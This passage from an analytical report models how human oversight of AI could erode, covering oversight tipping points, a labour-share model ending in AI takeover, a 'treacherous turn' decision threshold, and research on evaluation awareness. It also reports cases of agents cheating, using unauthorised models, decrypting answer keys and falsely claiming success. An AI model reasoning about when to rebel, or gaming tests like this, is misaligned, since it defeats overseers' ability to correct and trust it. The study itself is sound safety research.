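People are likely to need AI systems to help them oversee other AI systems, as in the experiments with weaker overseers described earlier. But these helpers are useful only while people can tell whether they are doing the job properly. Good oversight lets people correct flaws in the helpers, which can then improve oversight further. If oversight weakens, people miss more of those flaws, and the helpers' work on oversight gets worse.

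A simple equation shows how this feedback can create a tipping point. Let $O$ be the share of AI misbehaviour that people and their helpers catch and correct, from 0 to 1:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = (h + O^2)(1 - O) - cO$$

The first term is the improvement in oversight. People working without AI contribute a fixed amount, $h$. AI helpers contribute $O^2$, because better oversight lets people entrust more work to them and makes more of that work sound. The factor $1 - O$ slows the improvement as less misbehaviour remains to be found. The last term is the loss of oversight as new AI systems make existing checks obsolete at a rate $c$, which rises with the speed of AI development.

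The table shows where oversight settles if $h$ is 0.01 and $c$ slowly rises to 0.27 and then falls again.

| Rate at which checks become obsolete, $c$ | Misbehaviour caught as $c$ rises | Misbehaviour caught as $c$ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.17 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.20 | 73% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.27 | 4% | 4% |

Oversight worsens steadily as $c$ rises to 0.26. Just above that value, the stable state disappears and oversight falls to 4%. Lowering $c$ to 0.25 doesn't restore oversight, because the helpers are now too unreliable to rebuild it. Oversight recovers only when $c$ drops below about 0.18, an effect called hysteresis.

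In this equation, the long-run level of oversight jumps to a lower value when $c$ passes the tipping point, but oversight falls continuously over time, and slowly at first if $c$ is only just past that point. People who noticed the fall early could still prevent the collapse by slowing AI development.

The outcome also depends heavily on $h$, how much people can do without AI. If $h$ is above 1/27, or about 0.037, oversight declines continuously, with no tipping point. If $h$ is zero, oversight that has fallen to zero never recovers, however low $c$ becomes.

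This equation is only an illustration, but more detailed models can behave the same way. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) models a supervisor that has to distinguish as many kinds of behaviour as the AI system can show. If the supervisor falls behind, supervision starts to break down, which makes the supervisor fall further behind.

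Even a mild breakdown can create a tipping point. Suppose supervision normally loses 10% of its effectiveness a year, for example because staff leave and the AI model changes. If the breakdown sets in over a narrow range, equal to 5% of the variety the supervisor must cover, an extra loss of about 2 percentage points a year is enough to create a tipping point.

Li and Lu also calculate that the effort needed to keep up has a ceiling that depends on the range of tasks an AI system performs, not on how capable it is. The ceiling rises with the logarithm of that range, so it only doubles when the range grows from 1,000 to a million. If this is right, companies could keep very capable systems manageable by limiting what they work on. But the formula doesn't account for a system that deliberately disguises its behaviour. Li and Lu acknowledge that nobody has measured a deployed system in the state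 that worries them, where its abilities have emerged but supervision can't be sustained.

Laws could also fail suddenly under gradually increasing pressure. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models a legal doctrine that requires human oversight of AI to remain effective. Pressure on the doctrine increases when wrongdoing becomes harder to prove or when more companies share the same AI models. The basic version of the model has two stable states when the pressure is between 1.66 and 3.05 on the model's scale. As the pressure gradually rises through this range, the doctrine holds until it fails abruptly at 3.05. A lawmaker who looked only at whether the doctrine still worked would see little reason to change it before it failed.

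### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to quantify the oversight race. Its model, mainly the work of David Johnston, divides the AI labour used to build new AI systems into two pools: cooperative labour, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative labour, which makes later systems harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Labour is divided by task, so if an AI system behaves uncooperatively in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour belongs to the uncooperative pool.

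Four quantities connect the pools:

- Leakage is the uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for instance by training a new model badly. EleutherAI's central estimate is 6.2% of what they produce.
- Self-propagation is how effectively uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central value is 1, which means equally well.
- Monitoring is the accumulated stock of audits, filters and other tools that cover known kinds of misbehaviour.
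- Evasion is everything that makes misbehaviour harder to see. Some of it is deliberate, but it also grows as AI systems become larger and more complex.

The model represents monitoring and evasion as abstract amounts, $m$ and $e$, without specifying techniques. Monitoring covers a share $m/(m+e)$ of misbehaviour. EleutherAI puts this share at 50% today and assumes that developers have fixed a little over half of the problems they know about. Fixes therefore stop about 28% of uncooperative labour.

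If $q$ is the uncooperative share of AI labour, it changes according to

$$\frac{dq}{d\sigma} = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q\right), \qquad F_u = (1-f)\,\big[\,\ell\,(1-q+p) + s\,q\,\big]$$

$F$ is all the new labour and $F_u$ is the uncooperative part. The uncooperative share rises when new labour is more uncooperative than existing labour. In the brackets, $\ell$ is leakage, $s$ is self-propagation and $p$ is human labour relative to AI labour. Fixes remove a fraction $f$ of the result. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones.

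The model measures time, $\sigma$, by the growth of AI labour rather than in years. EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles about every five months, but a different rate would only change how quickly the system moves along the same path.

At the start, people do five times as much work as AI systems, and 5% of AI labour is uncooperative. Self-propagation has little effect because most new labour comes from people or cooperative systems. As AI labour grows, the human contribution becomes negligible and uncooperative systems have more influence on new labour. The uncooperative share then rises even though leakage and self-propagation stay the same.

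In the central case, the uncooperative share of AI labour eventually settles at about 25%. If 25 of 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative and human labour no longer matters, the 75 cooperative units produce 4.7 new uncooperative units and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 29.7. Monitoring has become less effective by then, and fixes stop only about 19% of this amount, leaving 24. Some of the work that fixes intercept is lost, so total new production is 96 units, of which the 24 uncooperative units are again 25%.

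EleutherAI regards anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls the exact figure somewhat arbitrary. The table shows how single changes to the central case affect the long-run result.

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Below 10% |
| Self-propagation at least 30% less effective | Below 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
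| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Below 10% |
| Self-propagation 3–4% more effective | Full takeover |

Monitoring and fixing depend on each other. Even extremely fast fixing can't bring the share below about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Leakage and self-propagation depend partly on how hard AI systems are to control, so people may have less influence over them than over spending on monitoring.

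The last row of the table shows a tipping point. According to the model's equations, a 3% rise in self-propagation brings the long-run share of uncooperative labour to around 35%. With a 4% rise, no stable mixture remains, and uncooperative labour eventually takes over completely.

But the takeover needn't be sudden, because its speed depends on how far self-propagation is past the tipping point. With a 4% rise, the uncooperative share would take many decades to grow from 30% to 70%, even if AI labour kept doubling every five months. With a 35% rise, the highest in EleutherAI's simulations, it would take between two and three years.

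### What the model says against a sudden event

In EleutherAI's model, AI labour matches human labour after about a year, but nothing special happens at that point. The forces that decide the outcome are at work before then and continue long afterwards. People often assume that the outcome depends on whether AI systems are safe when humans hand AI research over to them. EleutherAI concludes that safety at the handover isn't enough, because oversight has to keep repairing itself.

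In the central case, starting with a smaller share of uncooperative labour doesn't prevent a high-risk result, because the share still rises to the same long-run level. Temporarily reducing the share would therefore only delay that result.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a contest in finance in which an attacker's capability erodes a defender's preventive measures, while those measures hold back the attacker's capability. From some starting points the defender contains the attack, and from others the attack grows out of control. Two defenders in almost the same position can end up with opposite results if they start on different sides of the line between these outcomes, so an early lead could be decisive.

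On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour, and takes more than five years after the match to pass 20%. Many of the simulated futures are faster. Among those that end above 20%, half have crossed that level within about 1.4 years of the match, and a quarter within five months. If work on a law began a year before the match and took three years to pass and enforce, the law would come too late in most of these cases.

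This smoothness arises partly because EleutherAI's model keeps leakage and self-propagation constant. A sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, describes something close to such a jump. In it, an AI system called Agent-3 is unreliable but isn't working against its developer, while its successor, Agent-4, is actively doing so. To represent Agent-4, EleutherAI raises leakage to 90%. Keeping the uncooperative share to just over 10% would then require 30 times as much progress in both monitoring and fixing.

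One reason to expect leakage to rise, though not necessarily in one jump, is that an AI system with a broad goal, such as increasing its company's market share, meets more conflicts with safety rules than one with a narrow task. EleutherAI considered this argument but kept leakage constant, partly because the tests behind its estimate already put models in situations with conflicting incentives. However, more capable systems might resolve those conflicts differently.

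Self-propagation could also vary from month to month, for example if uncooperative systems found a new way to influence their successors and developers took a while to block it. In the basic simulations, 35% of futures stay below the 10% line. That share falls to 25–29% with moderate variation and 20–27% with large variation. Bad periods outweigh good ones because a bad period might lead to a permanent loss of control.

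The model also doesn't include uncooperative systems attacking the cooperative ones or seizing control, which is what people who expect a sudden takeover worry about most. It tracks shares of labour, and EleutherAI says it works best while the uncooperative share is small. But a share that rose smoothly to 25% could make an abrupt takeover possible. In the earlier example of Lanchester's square law, 200 AI systems out of 1,000 units reversed the result of a conflict by changing sides. The model is therefore better evidence that the conditions for a takeover could develop gradually than that the takeover itself would be gradual.

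### Telling a good path from a bad one

Developers can observe only the part of the uncooperative share that monitoring reveals, but in the simulations this part helps predict the outcome. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour matches human labour, the chance of staying below the 10% line rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. When the same comparison is made with AI labour at five times human labour, the chances are 79% and 22%.

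Uncooperative systems can't immediately hide their growth because they need time to develop new ways to evade monitoring. Existing monitoring still catches part of what they do in the meantime, so a sudden increase in misbehaviour should produce a visible hump in detected cases, even if monitoring catches only 10% of it. A slow increase is harder to recognise because evasion can grow alongside it.

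Observed misbehaviour can reveal a problem, but as EleutherAI puts it, "a clean record never certifies safety." If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of tasks, the true share must be above 10%. However, for every good path in the simulations, there is a bad path on which the observed rate of misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's rate indefinitely.

One way to estimate how much misbehaviour audits miss is to test old models again with new methods. If a new audit finds misbehaviour in 4% of an old model's tasks and the original audit found it in 2%, the original audit missed at least half of it. If even newer audits stop finding more, researchers can estimate the total. Anthropic's published results are partly consistent with this pattern, since newer audits have tended to give the same models worse scores. However, the estimates would always arrive late, and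 they would be most useful if developers had preserved old models and the conditions in which they worked.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter guide to the model, argues that deception would distort observed misbehaviour before it changed the underlying rates of leakage and self-propagation. That is a good reason to measure those rates separately, but researchers would still have to infer them partly from behaviour, which a sufficiently deceptive system could also manipulate.

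The current estimates are very rough. EleutherAI based its figure of 2.5% for observed misbehaviour mainly on two sources. OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of responses, depending on the model. Google DeepMind found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, but in only a fraction of a percent when the simulations were more realistic. Dividing 2.5% by the assumed 50% coverage gives the starting share of 5%. Under other plausible readings of the evidence, the starting share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 67%.

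The weakest assumption may be that all of this misbehaviour can propagate itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that hardly any of it does today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour were self-propagating, the uncooperative pool would settle at about 1.5%. EleutherAI expects this fraction to increase as AI systems do more to build their successors, but it has no measurement of how much or how soon.

Johnston doesn't put much weight on the model's forecasts. He is more confident that researchers could eventually build a useful warning system from this kind of model, which seems fair. The 25% figure could easily be wrong, but the model identifies quantities that would make a large difference and that researchers could try to measure. A small error in one of them can change the long-run prediction from a stable mixture to a takeover.

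### When people lose the skills they need

Oversight also depends on people being able to check an AI system's work or do it themselves. In the simple equation, the contribution people make without AI determines whether oversight has a tipping point and whether it can recover from a collapse. That contribution shrinks if people lose their skills through disuse.

*The enrichment paradox*, which models how skills decline as people adopt AI, describes this process with the equation

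$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha\,(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

Here $H$ is human skill, from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of work that people delegate to AI. People learn at rate $\alpha$, but only from the work they still do themselves, and they forget at rate $\beta$ in proportion to what they delegate. In a second equation, delegation rises when AI is more skilled than people and when other people are already delegating. As people lose skill, AI looks better by comparison, so they delegate more.

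There is evidence that skills can decline in this way. The paper cites a study in which students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions later scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. In another study, doctors' success at finding precancerous growths in the colon fell by 21% after 12 weeks of working with AI. But students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers avoided the decline, so the effect depends on how people use AI as well as how capable it is.

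Average skill in the simulated population falls most steeply when AI capability is about 0.85. It is only 0.162 at a capability of 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. In the underlying equations, a fully skilled society and a fully dependent one can both exist at any capability below 1, and the skilled state becomes unstable only at 1. Skill collapses earlier in the simulation because it has only 100 people, and chance events push some of them into dependence before capability reaches 1. Each person can become dependent at a different time, so the average may fall steeply without jumping.

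People recover lost skills slowly because learning builds on existing skill. The constant $\varepsilon$, which the paper usually sets at 0.01, represents what people can relearn from almost nothing. With that value, people who have lost all their skill and stop using AI relearn about 25 times more slowly at first than people who still have half of it. The paper suggests that a society that had delegated a skill for ten years might need centuries of practice to recover it. That estimate is far from established, because raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.25 cut the recovery time from 78 units to 28, and good training programmes or written records could make relearning easier still.

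In the simulations, regular practice without AI greatly improves long-run skill. With AI capability at 0.90, one day in five without AI nearly doubles it, from 0.159 to 0.305, and two days in five raise it to 0.528. Aviation regulators already encourage pilots to fly manually for similar reasons.

The paper states that the threshold is untested. The studies support the idea that people forget skills they don't use, but not the prediction that skill collapses at a critical level of AI capability. The paper's estimates for current systems also raise doubts. It puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025, which would mean that AI passed the critical level more than three years ago, yet human skill has not generally collapsed since then. The model may describe a much slower process, or, as the paper accepts is possible, the test scores behind those numbers may overstate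 what AI can do in real work.

### Losing control with or without a final event

People could lose control even if every AI system cooperated with its developers. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI could steadily weaken human influence over society's main systems, without a single great advance or any openly hostile AI. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would depend less on its citizens' work and taxes, and might respond less to what they wanted.

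EleutherAI's model would not capture this outcome if the AI systems were cooperative. Better monitoring for misbehaviour might not prevent it either, since the systems could be doing what their owners asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that prevention would require research, regulation, international coordination and deliberate efforts to strengthen human influence.

The process has no obvious threshold. Human influence could decline gradually, without falling much faster in any year than in the year before. Such a loss wouldn't be sharp by the definition used earlier, but it could still become irreversible if people gave up the means of reversing it. A slow loss gives people more time, but it may also give them less reason to act at any particular moment.

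The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which AI gradually makes society less resilient until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this process could end abruptly.

The equation for oversight shows how gradual weakening can make a sudden failure possible. When $c$ is 0.20, oversight catches 73% of misbehaviour and can recover from any shock that leaves it above 20%. At 0.25, it catches 58% and recovers only if it stays above 37%. At 0.26, it catches 50% and has to stay above 46%, so a loss of five percentage points is enough to cause a collapse. The same shock would have done no lasting damage when AI development was slower, even though it would look like the cause of the collapse.

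*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts for combining gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. An economic crisis, a war or a public reaction against AI could interrupt that progress. The interruption might give people time to rebuild their institutions, or it might be the final shock if they already depended heavily on AI.

A stock market crash in 2010 is a small example of abrupt failure after gradual change. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recounts how automated trading spread over several years before one very large sale, then rapid selling by other programs, wiped almost $1 trillion off US share prices within minutes. The crash was reversible, and prices rebounded in less than half an hour.

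## How an AI's knowledge of its own position could change its conduct abruptly

Unlike the mechanisms described so far, this one requires an AI system to understand its own situation. Such a system might cooperate with its overseers while it expected to lose a struggle against them, and stop cooperating once it expected to win. Its conduct could then change abruptly even though its abilities had grown gradually.

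### The decision threshold

Suppose an AI agent can either go on cooperating with its overseers or act against them. It values success at $W$, failure at $L$ and continued cooperation at $S$. If its chance of success is $p$, acting is worth $pW + (1-p)L$ on average, which is better than cooperating when

$$p > \frac{S-L}{W-L}$$

If $W$ is 100, $L$ is 0 and $S$ is 30, the threshold is 30%. For an agent with a 29% chance of success, acting is worth 29 and cooperating is worth 30, so it cooperates. If its chance rises to 31%, acting is worth 31, so it acts.

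The agent's best choice changes abruptly at the threshold. The two options are worth almost the same to the agent there, so it gains very little by switching, but its overseers go from facing no attempt to facing one with a 31% chance of success.

People can move the threshold. If they made cooperation worth 60 to the agent, it would wait until its chance of success passed 60%, so an attempt would come later but be more likely to succeed. If failure were less bad for the agent, so that $L$ was 20, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. The values can also change suddenly. If the operators announced that they were about to replace the agent, and cooperation became worth only 10 to it, an agent with a 15% chance of success would switch at once without having become any more capable.

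### Bostrom's treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, calls this kind of change a treacherous turn. Bostrom imagines that driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in an isolated environment. It behaves better as its intelligence increases, so the researchers release it. But the rule that smarter is safer holds only up to a "pivot point". Once the system is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals.

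All of the researchers' evidence comes from one side of the threshold. More tests on that side would make them more confident but would not provide evidence about what happens on the other side.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, distinguishes two abilities that could change how an agent decides to act. One is the ability to take what it wants by force. Without it, an agent may prefer to trade and cooperate because it gets more that way. The other is the ability to resist being shut down or having its goals changed. An agent might gain these abilities at different times, so its conduct could change twice.

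A treacherous turn can begin without a plan to deceive anyone. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it had behaved well because it knew of no better method, so researchers who searched an earlier version for a hidden plan would have found nothing. If the AI couldn't yet overcome resistance, it might then start to conceal its idea.

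### How self-knowledge sets the sharpness

The agent has to act on an estimate of its chances, and the estimate may be wrong. Suppose its estimate equals the true chance $p$ plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the threshold is $p^*$, the probability that it acts is

$$P(\text{act}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{p - p^*}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The transition width, from 10% to 90%, is about $2.56\,\sigma$. (The formula is an approximation, since a real estimate can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%.)

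The table uses a threshold of 30% and compares an agent whose typical error is 10 percentage points with one whose typical error is 1 point.

| True chance of success | Acts, with an error of 10 points | Acts, with an error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | almost never |
| 20% | 16% | almost never |
| 28% | 42% | 2% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 32% | 58% | 98% |
| 40% | 84% | almost always |

The transition runs from a true chance of 17% to 43% with the larger error, and from 28.7% to 31.3% with the smaller one. If the true chance rose by two points a month, the first transition would take about 13 months and the second less than six weeks. With a response lag of six months, only the second would be sharp. Better self-knowledge therefore makes the change steeper, but the change becomes a jump only if the error disappears.

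Poor self-knowledge also produces early failures. If 1,000 agents with the larger error each faced the choice when the true chance of success was 10%, about 23 would act and about 21 of them would fail, revealing an aim the others shared. Agents with the smaller error would not act at that stage.

Failed attempts help only if people have time to respond to them. If one success were enough for a permanent loss of control and all 23 agents acted at once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 91%. If the attempts came one at a time and people shut down every agent after the first failure, the chance would be 10%.

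The errors also have to be independent for the change in conduct to be gradual. A thousand copies of one model, given the same information, might all misjudge their chances in the same way and then change their conduct at about the same moment. Their poor self-knowledge would make that moment hard to predict, but it would not make the change gradual.

A consistent error, by contrast, shifts the transition but leaves it just as narrow. If an agent always overestimates its chances by 20 points, it acts when its true chance is only 10%. Overconfident agents act too early and usually fail. If they became better calibrated, their attempts would stop for a time and resume later with a higher chance of success.

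### Can models tell when they are being tested?

To judge whether it could get away with something, an agent would need to know, among other things, whether it was in a test or in ordinary use. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". It is a small part of situational awareness, but the part they have measured most.

The AUROC is a common measure of how well a model or classifier distinguishes tests from real use. It is the probability that the model or classifier rates a transcript from a test as more test-like than one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

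*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness rose smoothly with model size in a study of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes did better on larger models, following a power law, and the researchers suggested that this would allow forecasts of awareness in future models. But they had left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the pattern, because they suspected that those models had seen test data during training.

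*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) restored Qwen to the analysis and tested more sizes within each family. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and ended at 0.73 at 32 billion. Among three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily with size, from 0.76 to 0.59. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the test. The power law therefore looks doubtful, at least as a rule for every family.

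Training seems to affect a model's evaluation awareness more than size does. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the AUROC, while instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

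Much of this apparent awareness came from recognizing formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which a test could look like casual conversation and a real request could look like a test, the best score fell to 0.622. One Gemma model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, hardly better than guessing. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that smaller models relied on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reasoned about its context. Awareness based on context would be more useful to a model in an unfamiliar situation.

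Commercial models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in every closed-model family, with Anthropic's scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83. These scores measure how well a model can identify tests when asked, not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested.

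Researchers study unprompted awareness by looking for remarks about being tested in what a model writes. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during its training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they also became much more common during training that aimed only to improve the model's abilities. A developer could therefore increase this form of self-knowledge unintentionally.

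Heidari and colleagues followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for awareness of being tested. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after basic training to 3.4% after the first round of fine-tuning and 6.1% at the end. Most of those signs were weak or ambiguous.

The same answers gave very different results when the judge used a scale from 0 to 100. The share with any sign of awareness was 15% after basic training and between 57% and 67% at every later stage. Whether awareness appeared to grow gradually or suddenly therefore depended on the scoring, as with the emergent abilities discussed earlier. Heidari and colleagues also found that they could distinguish tests from conversations by a model's internal activity, even though this signal barely correlated with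 what the model wrote from one prompt to the next. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

It is less clear how strongly awareness of being tested changes conduct. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions. Heidari and colleagues also cite research on open models that found only a limited effect. Nayan and colleagues added framings to harmful requests and found that telling models "this is a real situation" reduced compliance by 5.8 percentage points, while telling them that a grader would assess the answer reduced it by 4.8 points. A model that simply behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere should have responded to those two framings in opposite ways.

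### Can models predict their own success?

The decision threshold depends more directly on an agent's estimate of its own chances of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but GPT and Llama models showed no trend with general ability.

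The second experiment closely matches the threshold formula. A model was offered nine programming contracts, one at a time. It earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one and got nothing if it declined. With $W = 1$, $L = -1$ and $S = 0$, a model that maximised its expected profit should accept when its chance of success exceeds 50%. Across 512 such sequences, nearly all of each model's decisions were consistent with a threshold applied to its own stated confidence. The models were risk-averse, so their thresholds tended to be above 50%.

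Barkan and colleagues arranged the contracts so that each model could solve about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and was accepting roughly half by the fifth contract, although its stated confidence had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Modest changes in confidence could therefore produce large changes in conduct, at least in a harmless setting where the researchers had supplied the goal.

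Working through a long task doesn't necessarily improve a model's estimate of its own success. In a third experiment, with 499 software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only one of the ten models tested became substantially less overconfident. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks were on average 77% confident of success but succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, their confidence had fallen only to 65%.

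More recent models are still overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) showed three models descriptions of 100 computer tasks and compared the models' predictions of their own success with the results. The large model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set of 89 tasks, the three models overestimated their success by 15, 24 and 41 points.

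If the same errors applied to acting against overseers, an agent like GLM-5.2 that acted once it estimated a 30% chance of success would act when its true chance was about 17%. With the same threshold, an agent that overestimated by 38 points would act however poor its chances were. But nobody has shown that the errors carry over. Barkan and colleagues suggest repeating their experiments on tasks in which a model tries to get past a monitor, which would more directly measure how well it knows its chances against overseers. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

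### A stable goal, a single decision-maker and patience

The threshold calculation assumes that the agent has a goal and would rather pursue it against people's wishes than cooperate with them. If the agent values cooperation at least as much as a successful rebellion, it will not rebel, however likely success is. In the contract experiment, the models behaved roughly as if they were maximising a goal, but the goal came from their instructions. An agent whose goals changed with its instructions would have no fixed threshold.

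Accurate self-knowledge produces a sharp change only among agents with similar aims. Suppose agents estimate their chances of success to within 1 point, but their aims differ, so their thresholds for acting vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The share that acts then rises from 10% to 90% as the actual chance of success rises by about 26 points. The range is almost the same for agents with identical aims whose estimates have an error of 10 points.

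The calculation also assumes that one decision-maker controls the timing. If 1,000 agents make independent estimates with a typical error of 10 percentage points, the most optimistic one will overestimate its chance of success by about 32 points on average. If each agent acts once its estimate reaches 30%, at least one would probably act when the true chance was close to zero. That attempt could alert people and ruin the plans of more careful agents. Copies that shared errors or followed one coordinator would behave more like a single agent. Cascades like those described earlier could also draw in agents that would not have acted alone.

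An agent that can wait compares acting now with acting later. Suppose its chance of success is 40% now and would be 80% in a year, with the same values for success and failure as before. Acting now is worth 40. If the agent has a 90% chance of still being in use next year with its goals intact, waiting is worth 72, even ignoring what it gains from cooperating in the meantime. If its chance of lasting that long intact is only 40%, waiting is worth 32, so it does better by acting now. Developers who often replace or retrain their systems might therefore provoke earlier attempts that are less likely to succeed.

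But an agent might not mind being replaced. Bostrom describes an AI that expects its programmers to give its successor similar goals. In the original example, failure might then be worth 28 to the agent instead of 0, because its successor would keep pursuing those goals. The threshold would fall from 30% to less than 3%. Such an AI might even deliberately malfunction in a way that reassured its engineers and led them to trust the next design more. AI systems could then bide their time over several generations, even if no single system waited for long.

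### Three readings of the unauthorised actions of 2026

Several AI systems took unauthorised actions in 2026. Wiblin (2026) describes many of them in a video about METR's report that May on the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal rogue deployment", a small unauthorised operation that might, for example, obtain extra computing power. It also found that the agents were too poor at strategy to do serious damage.

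In one case, a user told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem by using an older model through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the answers, found another model free online and used that instead. When METR made one programming task hard enough, the same model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Heidari and colleagues describe another case, in which it was searching the web for answers to a set of 1,266 test questions. On two of them, after searching honestly without success, it worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It tried to do the same on 16 others.

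These cases could be premature attempts by agents whose aims conflict with people's. Agents with poor self-knowledge would be likely to try too early and fail, and METR found that the models had very poor strategic judgement. Its tester at Anthropic wrote 16 plans for evading oversight that would work and 16 that wouldn't, and the company's best internal models could hardly tell them apart. The tester thought a Claude model acting against the company would be caught within days, or weeks at most. But poor judgement doesn't show that an agent's aims conflict with people's, and in these cases the agents were trying to finish a task or get a better score.

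That fits a narrower motive, which is also METR's explanation as Wiblin presents it. Training rewards models for appearing to solve the task they are given, including when they cheat without anyone noticing. The threshold formula helps explain why they cheat most on the hardest tasks. Suppose full marks are worth 1 to the agent, and failure is worth 0 whether or not it cheated. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding honestly, cheating raises its expected score only if the cheat is more than 90% likely to work. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, cheating raises its expected score whenever the cheat has any chance of working.

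On this reading, developers could reduce cheating by rewarding honesty more. If an agent received a reward of 0.4 for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, it would cheat only when the cheat had more than a 40% chance of working. An agent that cares only about its present task also has no reason to wait years for a better opportunity, so a treacherous turn is less likely. It could still do great harm if the task was large enough or the quickest way to finish it was to take resources from others.

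Badly designed tests also played a part. The account had no credit, and some of the tasks that preceded the Hugging Face attack were impossible by mistake. According to Wiblin, companies report much less cheating in general than METR found on its hardest tasks. Test results may therefore overstate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. The rate can also vary widely between models. In OpenAI's test of an impossible programming task, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time, compared with 7% and 10% for the two models before it.

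But ordinary work also includes expired accounts, impossible requests and limits on computing power. It is also unclear whether models cheat because they think nothing is real. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit flaws in their instructions, found that the models very rarely mentioned being tested, although they may have recognised some tests without saying so.

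The best explanation for the cases described here seems to be that agents were pursuing narrow tasks in badly designed settings. Researchers could test this by repairing the tasks so that agents can finish them honestly. If finishing the task is the agents' only goal, most unauthorised actions should then stop. If the actions continued when they no longer helped with the task, that would be much stronger evidence of a conflicting goal. If incidents fell without such repairs, the result would be harder to interpret, because training might have made agents more honest, or agents might have become better at judging when an attempt would fail.

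## Whether gradual progress gives enough warning

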